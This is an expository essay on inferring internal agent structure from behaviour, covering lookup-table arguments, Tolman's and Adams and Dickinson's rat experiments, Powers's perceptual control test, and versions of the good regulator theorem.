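
If each entry is a single bit, the 30-step table takes up about 268 megabytes and fits easily on a phone. The 300-step table has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A lookup table for conversation would have to be much larger. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. He pointed out that storing them as a tree avoids repeating shared openings. If the tree holds only one reply to each remark, it branches only at the interrogator's 50 sentences, but the same figures still give about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

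Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good argument against a definition of intelligence, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what is inside an actual black box. Block also hoped that, with enough ingenuity, a machine of this general type might last long enough to imitate human conversation.

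The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a pure lookup table could last in a Turing test. In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he called the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against such tests. In his calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he assumed that speech carries about 16.7 bits per second, so each additional second multiplies the necessary storage by about 100,000. He also assumed, very generously, that a machine can store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across.

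On these assumptions, a table the size of the universe could cover a conversation of about 37 seconds. A universe ten times older, and correspondingly larger, would add less than one second. The limit falls to about 27 seconds once Shieber allows for the time signals need to cross the machine. At a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could cover less than six seconds.

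These figures apply to a table that covers every possible conversation. A smaller table could cover the most likely questions and fail on the rest, so the examiner must choose questions that its makers could not have predicted. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compared the test to a procedure in computer science in which a questioner becomes almost certain of a claim by asking random questions, without seeing how the other party finds the answers. In a shorter version of the argument, Shieber maintained that the test itself can reveal the further conditions that critics place on intelligence.

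### Limits on size

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used this idea against an earlier version of Block's paper, proposing that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. Altair's limit on policy length serves the same purpose.

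Limits of this kind became the standard way to exclude lookup tables because applying them requires little knowledge of the mechanism. An observer who knows how much space a device takes up and how densely it could store information can rule out a lookup table without opening the device.

Block replied that Dennett had conceded his point, because the amendment places a condition on internal processing. He was right, but such a limit can still be used in the agent structure problem. A theorem that infers a planner from good performance and small size would be informative, because assuming that a system is small does not already assume that it contains a planner.

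His other objection is that the condition is ambiguous. If intelligence has to avoid exponential growth, people may fail, since human thinking may only postpone that growth long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a table may pass a sufficiently short test, as the 30-step table on a phone illustrates. A limit on size excludes tables only if the task is long enough or varied enough for a complete table to exceed it.

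A device that meets the limit must exploit some regularity in its task, because most tables can't be compressed. There are 2 to the power of 2,147,483,646 ways to fill in the 30-step table with single bits, but fewer than 2 to the power of a billion programs shorter than a billion bits, so only a tiny fraction of the tables can have such a short program. The parity table is one of them. Merging all the histories that require the same responses from then on reduces its two billion entries to two states. But the resulting machine has no goal and no planner, so compression alone does not produce agent structure.

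A device may also combine small tables with simple rules. Block suggested that a hybrid of a few conversation trees and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as a bored or distracted person. In March 2026, the LessWrong post *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* argued that large language models resemble a huge collection of simple circuits. Commenters replied that many such circuits working in sequence might still produce general reasoning.

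Block's last examples are compact machines that simulate a person. One calculates the paths of all the particles in the person's body, another the activity of the neurons, and a third the psychological processes. Such a machine continues the simulation by solving the same equations again, so it need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block argued, more tentatively than he did about the table, that these machines would not think, because they would only manipulate descriptions of someone else's thinking.

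Even if he is right about thinking, the simulators are weaker counterexamples to the agent structure conjecture than the table. A machine that simulates a person's psychology has states corresponding to the person's beliefs, desires and plans, and changing one of these states would change the machine's behaviour much as the same change would in the person. In the particle simulation, the corresponding organisation would be spread over an enormous number of variables, and finding it might be as hard as finding a plan in a living brain.

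## Tests that change the goal or disturb the outcome

Despite the limits Moore proved, an experiment can distinguish two particular machines if the experimenter finds an input to which they respond differently. Psychologists looked for such inputs in two ways. Some changed what an animal could gain by an action and observed whether the action changed too. Others kept the goal the same and disturbed the outcome to see whether the organism would counteract the disturbance.

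### Rats in a maze without food

In the 1920s many American psychologists explained learning by stimulus–response connections. On this theory, a rat turns left at a corner because it found food after turning left there before, and the food strengthened the connection between the sight of the corner and the turn. The rat doesn't need to know where the food is. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought this was a poor account of what rats do. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that he caricatured the theory as one in which animals respond "helplessly" to one stimulus after another.

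In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points, and counted entries into blind alleys as errors. One group always found food at the end, and a second never did. The third found none until the end of the run on day 11. By that day the first group was making roughly three errors a run and the other two roughly seven. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group's errors fell to about the first group's level.

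One meal is unlikely to have strengthened fourteen correct turns. A meal that strengthened whatever the rats had just done would also have strengthened their errors on day 11. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food in the maze and used it once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), he described what such rats learn as a map.

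The result is good evidence that a rat can know something about a maze before its behaviour shows it. It is weaker evidence for a map, because a rat that had only learned which openings lead to dead ends could do just as well. The unfed rats also improved a little before day 11, so something may have been rewarding them, perhaps getting out of the maze. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found two persistent errors. Textbooks taught that the experiments had proved reward unnecessary for learning, and that Tolman's map was the only explanation.

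A map should also allow a rat to take a route it has never used. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to follow a roundabout path to food, then blocked the path and opened eighteen others that fanned out in straight lines. About 36 per cent of the rats chose the path that ended close to where the food had been, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. But there was a lamp near the food, and a rat could have headed for it without a map, just as some of Braitenberg's vehicles head for a light. Kim adds in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to replicate the result.

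The 1946 paper also defined what it means for a rat to expect food at a place. Roughly, the rat expects food there if it would take a path pointing straight to the place when it is hungry and its usual path is blocked. This definition describes behaviour in particular circumstances and names no internal part. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman used the maps of 1948 in the same spirit, as metaphors, and sometimes actual diagrams, for the causes of behaviour. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps in the remaining twelve years of his career, and he continued to describe his theoretical models as "merely an aid to thinking".

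However, Tolman wrote that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore answers that "field map" came from Tolman's older diagrams, but this doesn't explain why Tolman placed the map in "the rat's brain". Whatever Tolman meant, his experiments don't distinguish a layout stored in the brain from a set of learned connections between places.

### Making a known outcome worthless

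In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson removed rats' reason for doing something they had already learned to do, whereas Tolman and Honzik had given rats a reason to go to a place they already knew. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after eating the first food and others ill after eating the second, so that each group became averse to one food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food.

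The rats that had come to dislike the food they used to work for pressed less than the others. Illness itself can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something nasty, because it produced nothing. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) explains that when the outcome is withheld, the animal has to rely on what it learned in training about the result of its action and on how much it now wants that result.

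Two imaginary devices illustrate the inference. The first stores a link of 0.8 between pressing a lever and getting pellets, and a value of 10 for pellets. It multiplies the two and presses 8 times a minute. The second stores only the rate of 8, triggered by the sight of the lever. During training they can't be told apart, because both press at the same rate. If illness then lowers the value of pellets to 1, the first device slows to 0.8 presses a minute, but the second continues at 8 because it stores nothing about pellets. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second kind habit.

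A lookup table could also pass the test if its maker had included an entry for a rat that learned to press and then fell ill. But the maker would have to foresee every combination of foods the rat might want, and with ten levers for ten foods there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A device of the first kind needs only ten links and ten values.

The drop could also occur because the sight of the lever reminds the rat of pellets, and a rat that has come to dislike pellets therefore keeps away from the lever. Such a rat would have stored a link between the lever and the food, but none between its own action and the food. To test between these explanations, an experimenter can use a pole that yields one food when pushed left and another when pushed right. The rat sees the same pole either way, so if it stops pushing only in the direction that yields a food it has come to dislike, it must have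 linked the direction of the push to the food.

Researchers still use the test, often letting animals fill up on the outcome instead of making them ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse drank for 45 minutes before a test. On one day it drank the flavour it had earned by pressing a lever, and on another day it drank a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. Testing each mouse under both conditions keeps differences between animals from affecting the comparison.

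Even a clear drop implies much less than a full agent. The first imaginary device has a link and a separate value, but it has no map and doesn't search among plans. A thermostat also passes a crude version of the test. If someone turns down the dial, the thermostat stops heating at once, without first having to learn that heating now makes the room too warm. An engineer wired in the link between heating and temperature, whereas the rat had to learn its link, and the lever could as easily have delivered something else.

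### When pressing doesn't drop

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 food-rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After he made the food aversive, the first group pressed less in the test, but the second group pressed as much as rats that still liked the food. The usual interpretation is that practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit. If so, two rats can press the same lever for the same pellets but be organised differently inside, and an onlooker may not see the difference until the pellets lose their value.

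In later experiments, long training did not always make rats insensitive to the value of the outcome. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats remained sensitive to the value of the food despite long training if they could choose between actions that earned different foods. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained for at least 100 sessions still pressed less for alcohol if they had some beforehand.

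Klossek and colleagues found that choice also matters for children. Forty-two three- and four-year-olds touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to see clips from two cartoon series. Half could choose between two butterflies on each trial, and the other half saw one butterfly at a time. The experimenters then showed each child the same three clips from one series five times, to make them dull, and stopped rewarding touches with clips. The children who had been able to choose now preferred the butterfly that used to bring the other cartoon, while the others showed no such preference. Both groups had earned about ten clips from each series, so the amount of practice can't explain the difference.

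Unchanged pressing is also harder to interpret than a drop in pressing. Adams suggested that a well-practised rat may still represent the outcome, but only as something good, without the taste that the illness made repellent. The rat would then still be pressing for a result, and the experimenter would have devalued a detail that no longer guides it. Alternatively, practice may join approaching the lever, pressing it and going to the food tray into a single sequence, which the rat may choose for its result and then run through without reconsidering each step.

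People may also keep responding because they still value the outcome. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a food after eating their fill of it, while people with one day of practice pressed less. Three later studies failed to replicate the difference. In two of them most participants didn't adjust even after short training, which the researchers took to mean that the task creates habits within a day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food because they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later.

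Vázquez-Millán's team used money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participants money. Among 107 students, the length of training again made no difference, but most of them adjusted their responses. Habit-like pressing was more common where the devaluation had been less effective and among people who had misunderstood the instructions. The apparent habit may therefore be ordinary pursuit of a goal that the experimenter wrongly assumed to be gone. Of the rival explanations, this is probably the most damaging to claims about human habits.

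### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers argues in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers from 1960 onwards, that an organism controls what it perceives rather than what it does. Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, began to develop this view, now called perceptual control theory, at a veterans' hospital in Chicago in the 1950s.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains the idea with a car's cruise control. The driver sets it to 65 miles per hour, and the device opens or closes the throttle to reduce the gap between this "reference" speed and the measured speed. It can't detect hills, headwinds or a heavy trailer, yet it compensates for all of them. A passenger who knows the setting can predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will use, because fuel use has to vary with the road and the wind.

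A moving car has many effects, but its driver controls only some of them. Powers's book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) set out a test for identifying the controlled effects.

1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb it in a way that would change it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Compare the actual change with the change expected without control. If they match, the guess was wrong.
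4. If the actual change is much smaller, trace the action that opposed the disturbance.
5. Block the system's perception of the variable. If control then fails, the guess was probably right.

Suppose a hill should slow the car from 65 to 50 miles per hour, but it slows only to 64. The throttle has opened, and the car slows to 50 if someone disconnects the speed sensor. Speed therefore passes the test, while fuel flow fails at the third step because it changes freely with the hill.

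### Hand, cursor and disturbance

Powers often used a tracking task. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer adds a slowly varying disturbance that the person can't see. If h is the position of the hand, d the disturbance and c the distance of the cursor from the mark, then

c = h + d.

Perfect control would keep c, the only thing the person could see, at zero. The hand would then always cancel d exactly (h = −d), even though the person could not see d.

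Real control is imperfect, and one might expect the small remaining errors to correlate with the hand movements they cause. A simple device shows why they need not. Let it move its hand at a speed proportional to the error,

rate of change of h = −kc,

with k = 10, and let the disturbance be 10 sin t. Without control the cursor would swing 10 units to each side. With control it swings about 1 unit, and over complete cycles the correlations are as follows.

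| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| hand and disturbance | −0.995 |
| cursor and disturbance | 0.10 |
| hand and cursor | 0 |

The cursor is the device's only input, but its position has no correlation with the position of the hand. The error is largest in the middle of the hand's range, because the hand moves fastest there, and zero at either end, where the hand is momentarily still. Large errors occur equally often with the hand moving left or right through the middle, so they cancel out in the correlation.

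Powers's *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) and later work by the psychologist Richard Marken reported much the same pattern in practised participants. Hand movements correlated with the disturbance at around −0.99 and with the cursor's movements at close to zero. Marken also repeated a disturbance without telling the participants. Their hand movements were nearly identical on the two runs, but the cursor's movements were not.

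A psychologist who looked for the stimulus that best predicts the response would pick the disturbance, which the participants couldn't see, and dismiss the visible cursor. This is a serious warning for anyone who infers structure from correlations, but it depends on which variables they correlate. In the simple device, the speed of the hand has a correlation of −1 with the cursor, so an observer who measured speed would find the connection. A person's reaction time and unsteadiness make it harder to find.

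### A knot held by a nail

Passive objects also resist pushes, so resistance alone is not enough to show control. Powers liked to demonstrate control with two rubber bands knotted together. An experimenter pulls one end around while another person holds the other end and tries to keep the knot over a dot. If the bands are equally stiff and the other person's hand stays still, the knot moves 5 centimetres when the experimenter moves their end 10 centimetres. Instead, the other person moves their hand 10 centimetres the opposite way, and the knot stays over the dot.

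If a nail replaces the person, and the band on that side is swapped for one nine times as stiff, the knot moves only 1 centimetre when the experimenter moves the free end by 10. Someone who expected the knot to follow the experimenter's hand would conclude, at the third step, that something was controlling it, while someone who knew the band's stiffness would have expected 1 centimetre and concluded that nothing was. Similarly, the marble in a bowl passes the test only if the expected change ignores the slope.

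The last two steps distinguish the nail from the person. The nail doesn't move to oppose the pull, and covering it with a cloth makes no difference, whereas a blindfolded person soon fails to keep the knot over the dot. But these steps require the experimenter to see what is at the other end and to know what it senses. If a box hides everything except the knot, a stiff band and a weak motor with a position sensor might both let the knot move 1 centimetre, and the test can't tell them apart without some knowledge of the structure inside.

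### An outcome and a reference value

When Powers's test works, it identifies a variable and its reference value, the value to which the system keeps returning it. If the person decides to hold the knot two centimetres to the left of the dot, the experimenter can discover this without asking. The system need not store the reference value anywhere. Cruise control has an internal signal for 65 miles per hour, but the tracking device in the example has no internal signal for zero and keeps the cursor there using only a rule for moving the hand.

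Devaluation tests for a link between an action and a result that is absent at the time. Powers's test isn't designed to detect such links, because a controller can respond to the present state of its variable without predicting anything. A subject can pass the devaluation test without making continuous corrections. For example, a woman who stops buying sandwiches from a vending machine after one made her ill has passed, even if each push of the button was over too quickly for her to correct it.

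The two tests can give opposite results for the same rat. In his foreword to Powers's papers, Marken counted lever presses among the results that organisms control. If someone stiffens the lever or moves it a little, a well-practised rat may push harder or reach further, and the lever still goes down. The position of the lever then passes Powers's test. But the same rat may keep pressing after its food has become repellent, so by Adams and Dickinson's standard the food is not its goal. Powers proposed that control systems form a hierarchy, in which higher systems set the reference values of lower ones. In those terms, something in the rat is still setting the reference value "lever down", and the devaluation test shows only that this setting doesn't depend on how much the rat now values the food.

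## The good regulator theorem

The experiments on rats and on people tracking a cursor each gave evidence about one kind of organism doing one task. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which contained a proof that they thought applied to successful regulators in general. Designers of complex control systems had treated making a model as optional. Conant and Ashby concluded that it is compulsory, and that a brain must also model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. The paper's title claims much more than its proof establishes. Other publications have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), by the agent-foundations researcher Alfred Harwood.

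### The setting

Conant and Ashby adapted their setting from Sommerhoff's directive correlation and illustrated it with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The set D contains the disturbances, such as the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light. S contains the events in the system to be regulated, here the bird and the gun, and R contains the events in the regulator, the hunter's brain. A function ψ maps an event s in S and an event r in R to an outcome z = ψ(s, r). Z is the set of all possible outcomes, and G is the subset of good ones, in which the shot hits the bird.

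One could call a regulator successful if the outcome is always in G, or if the outcomes stay close to a target on some numerical scale. Conant and Ashby chose a third measure, the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0 if the same outcome always occurs, 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, and about 1.585 bits if three are. Unlike a distance from a target, it also works for outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

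The paper also compares two ways for a regulator to get its information. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, however, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. Conant and Ashby considered the first method, regulation by error, "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation in the outcome. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had treated this same method, negative feedback, as the mark of purpose. The theorem applies to both kinds of regulation.

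### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby described a regulator by the probabilities p(r | s) with which it makes each response r when the system is in state s. They assumed the states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower H(Z). The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator makes a single response r = h(s) whenever s occurs, where h is a mapping from S to R. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

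The proof depends on the lemma that if an optimal regulator sometimes makes different responses to the same state, those responses must all lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in state s the regulator sometimes chose r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Making it choose one response slightly more often and the other slightly less often would move some probability from one outcome to the other. Moving it to the more probable outcome, or to either if they are equally probable, makes the two probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. For example, if both outcomes have probability 0.5, moving 0.1 from one to the other lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.971. But an optimal regulator already makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, so it can't have been choosing between responses with different outcomes.

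All the responses that the regulator makes in state s lead to the same outcome, so restricting it to any one of them leaves H(Z) unchanged. Doing this for every state leaves one response per state, which is the mapping h. "Simplest" here means only that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness, not that it has few parts or makes few different responses.

### Two regulators for three states

Suppose the system's state s is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the regulator can choose a response r of 0, 1 or 2. In one environment, the outcome is the remainder when s + r is divided by 3. In another, the outcome is r.

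| Responses to states 0, 1, 2 | Entropy if z = s + r modulo 3 | Entropy if z = r |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |

In the first environment, a constant response leaves the outcome as variable as the state. To reduce the outcome's entropy to 0, the regulator has to respond to state 1 with 2 and to state 2 with 1, so that the outcome is always 0. Anyone who sees the response can then work out the state.

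In the second environment, mirroring the state is as bad as choosing at random. The best regulator always responds with 0 and needs no information about the system. It still satisfies the theorem, because a function that sends every state to 0 is a mapping from S to R. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator is a model of the system, even though it contains no information about the system.

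The difference between the environments relates to Ashby's earlier law of requisite variety. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) gives the law's usual slogan, "Only variety can destroy variety." A more exact version requires that, under any one response, different states lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome from at most one state, so a regulator with k responses can bring at most k states to the same outcome. With three states and two responses, there must be at least two outcomes, as in the middle row of the table.

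The first environment meets this condition and the second does not. Where the condition holds, a regulator that always produces the same outcome must respond differently to every state, so its responses identify the states. The good regulator theorem alone doesn't imply this, because it requires one response per state but allows those responses to all be the same.

A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 measures the information a regulator needs. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains it by comparing "blind" policies, whose actions are independent of the environment's state, with "sighted" ones. If X is the state before the action A and Y is the state afterwards, then

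H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy could achieve and I(X; A) is the number of bits of information that the action carries about the state. In the first environment, adding a number chosen blindly never reduces the entropy, so B is 0 and removing all 1.585 bits requires at least 1.585 bits of information. In the second, a blind constant response removes everything. Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones differ in a similar way, since earplugs work without any information about the sound they block.

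This inequality also applies to regulators that are not optimal. But according to the post that explains the theorem, information about the state is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

### Objections to the theorem

The theorem covers only optimal regulators without unnecessary randomness, although the paper's title refers to every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators can be just as successful without being models in their sense, and called such regulators unnecessarily complex. The homeostat can be one of these, because more than one switch setting can steady its magnets under the same conditions, and where the switch stops depends on where it started.

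The theorem also does not apply to a regulator that falls slightly short of the optimum, as nearly all animals and machines do. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) borrows Conant and Ashby's idea of defining a model by isomorphism, but describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the first environment, one regulator could keep the outcome at 1 as reliably as another keeps it at 0. H(Z) is the same for both, even if 0 is a safe landing and 1 is a crash. Conant and Ashby began with a set G of good outcomes, but the proof doesn't use it. Using G would remove this objection but wouldn't make the theorem much more informative. If each state has some response that leads to a good outcome, a regulator can pick one such response for each state, and its choices again form a mapping.

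The most serious objection concerns the word "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". People who make a model usually reconstruct a system's variables or structure from some information about them. The regulator in the proof has nothing to reconstruct, because its probabilities p(r | s) already depend directly on the true state. It could copy the state to its output. The mapping h is a lookup table with one row per state, and three wires from a sensor to a motor would implement it in the first environment.

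Conant and Ashby knew that their conclusion depended on definitions, and remarked that adjusting the definitions could make almost any assertion true, including their own title. They discussed models ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that preserves only the connections, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They believed their definition picked out a case worth stating, but their conclusions about brains require a stronger definition.

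The stronger reading is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, states that by the theorem a regulator must contain a model, and that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature. A thermostat's response depends on the temperature, but the thermostat has no part that predicts future temperatures, and the proof gives no reason to expect one.

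### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator receives some data X instead of the system's true state S. If X determines S, the original proof still applies, and the response depends only on S. For cases where X leaves S uncertain, Wentworth replaced minimal entropy with maximal expected utility as the regulator's goal. The best response then depends only on the posterior distribution P(S | X), the probabilities of the possible states given the data. The regulator faces the same choice whenever two values of X give the same posterior, so responding to them differently would add unnecessary complexity.

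A regulator of this kind is equivalent to one that calculates the posterior, throws the data away and then acts, though it need not perform these steps itself.

Wentworth divided the task into two rounds to get a conclusion about what the regulator stores. The regulator first receives X and stores some information M. It then receives Y, which determines the "game" it has to play, and chooses a response using only M and Y. Suppose X is a hint about the colour of a hidden card. One hint makes red 60 per cent likely and another makes it 90 per cent likely. If the only game is an even-money bet on red, the regulator should bet on red after either hint and need not remember which one it received. But if Y may instead offer a ticket that costs 75 pence and pays £1 if the card is red, the regulator should buy the ticket after the second hint and refuse it after the first, so M has to distinguish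 the two hints. If tickets can come at any price, M has to distinguish any two hints that give red different probabilities, because some price lies between those probabilities.

Wentworth's theorem has four conditions.

1. The regulator's decisions are optimal.
2. Some information arrives earlier than the rest, and the regulator has to store what it needs until it decides.
3. It stores as little information as optimal decisions allow.
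4. For any two different posteriors, some game has a different best response under each.

It follows that M is isomorphic to the posterior distribution. A minimal memory merges two sets of data that give the same posterior, because they require the same responses in every game. If their posteriors differ, some game requires different responses, so the memory must keep them separate. Similarly, the smallest equivalent machine merges histories that no later input can distinguish.

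This result improves on the 1970 theorem because it concerns what the regulator must remember and not just how it responds. But it depends heavily on the storage limit, since a regulator that kept a complete record of X and worked out the probabilities later would perform just as well. The limit therefore serves the same purpose as the size limits that exclude lookup tables. A regulator that meets all four conditions has a model of the state, in a fairly strong sense, but it may have no planner, because it can choose its response from a table with an entry for each combination of M and Y.

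### Keeping the original measure

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the first step of his repair would also work for entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can choose the best response to each input separately, but one that minimises entropy can't. If one input always leads to outcome 0 and another always leads to outcome 1, the outcome has zero entropy given either input. But if the inputs are equally likely, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit overall, and the regulator might do better by making both inputs lead to the same outcome.

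In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), Harwood proved that the result does hold for entropy, even if the regulator sees only part of the environment and chance affects the outcome. Suppose that for some input x, the regulator chooses r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Keep its responses to all other inputs fixed. Let P₁ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always answered x with r₁, and P₂ the distribution if it always answered with r₂. The actual distribution is then the mixture

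qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂.

The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly greater if the parts differ. At least one of the two fixed responses therefore gives lower entropy than the mixture, unless P₁ and P₂ are the same. So an optimal regulator never randomises between responses that lead to different overall distributions. Harwood used a similar argument to show that an optimal regulator without unnecessary complexity gives the same response to any two inputs with the same posterior. The proof also drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that only one distribution of outcomes has the minimum entropy.

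Harwood pointed out that this theorem is behavioural, not structural, as are the 1970 theorem and the first step of Wentworth's repair.

A reader of Harwood's post complained that these theorems do not cover a real thermostat, which keeps a room near a chosen temperature over time, and asked for a practical example. Harwood replied that the setting was a toy model, and that reducing entropy is often necessary, though not sufficient, for achieving a goal. This is a reasonable defence of studying entropy, but it does not address the thermostat.

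### Beliefs that an observer attributes

A later theorem does cover the thermostat. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) considers a regulator and an environment that affect each other over many steps. Let x be the regulator's internal state and y the environment's state. An observer first chooses a set of good pairs (x, y). The regulator counts as good if the observer can find a nonempty subset K of the good pairs such that a system that starts in K stays in K forever. This definition requires neither minimal entropy nor simplicity.

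For example, suppose a room's temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one degree when the heater is off. After each change, a thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The observer counts temperatures from 18 to 21 as good. The four pairs that match each of these temperatures with the thermostat's heater setting can serve as K.

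| Heater now | Temperature now | Temperature next | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 18 | 19 | on |
| on | 19 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |
| off | 21 | 20 | off |

Virgo and colleagues then interpret each regulator state x as a belief that the environment's state y is one of the values paired with x in K. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 18 or 19 degrees and turned on the heater would expect 19 or 20. If the sensor then showed that the room was still below 20, they could conclude that it was at 19. The thermostat's new belief, 18 or 19, is less precise but still true, and the definition allows a regulator to forget information.

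The theorem states that a regulator is good in the original sense, with the set K, if and only if these beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are just another way of writing K.

Some of these beliefs are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief about the environment never changes, even if it holds a door open perfectly. A detective who eliminates suspects has many internal states, and the beliefs attributed to the detective change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems, including Braitenberg's vehicles, to lie between these two cases. They reconcile such machines with the claim that every regulator has a model by allowing the model to contain almost nothing.

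The attributed beliefs also depend on the observer. In the thermostat example, an observer could use only the two middle rows as K, since the system alternates between them forever. This observer would then describe the same thermostat as certain that the room is at 19 degrees whenever the heater is on. Virgo and colleagues accept this and present their theory as a version of Dennett's idea of a stance that an observer takes towards a system. They add that the patterns which make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. For example, the number of internal states limits how many different beliefs an observer can attribute to the system, so a two-state thermostat can have at most two. But the theorem guarantees an as-if description of any good regulator, so finding such a description is not evidence that the regulator has a separate part containing a model.

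### Extracting a model from a competent agent

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues set out to show that an agent's policy contains information about how the world works, regardless of what an observer attributes to the agent. They rejected the 1970 theorem as evidence for this because it establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and a deterministic policy could assign the same action to every state.

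Their own theorem relies on assumptions about the environment, the agent and its goals. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state fully and chooses its actions without randomness. It also receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n conditions to satisfy immediately, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. One can then estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

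√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the lever that opens a door 70 per cent of the time, P is 0.7. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.068 when n is 101, and a tenth of that when n is 10,001. If n is 1, the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved that this reflects a real difference between agents, because an agent that only has to bring about immediate results can be optimal without its policy revealing what the probabilities are. It may know which of two levers is more likely to open the door without knowing how likely either is.

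The goals play the same role here as the games in Wentworth's theorem, since in both cases the agent must know more because it has to be ready for many tasks. But Wentworth's regulator stores information about the world's current state, while Richens and colleagues recover the rules for how the world changes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, from predictors of an environment's dynamics to video generators, so the two results can easily sound more alike than they are.

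Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet the theorem's strong requirement of competence at every goal. They trained the agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on competence at every goal, at least in small environments.

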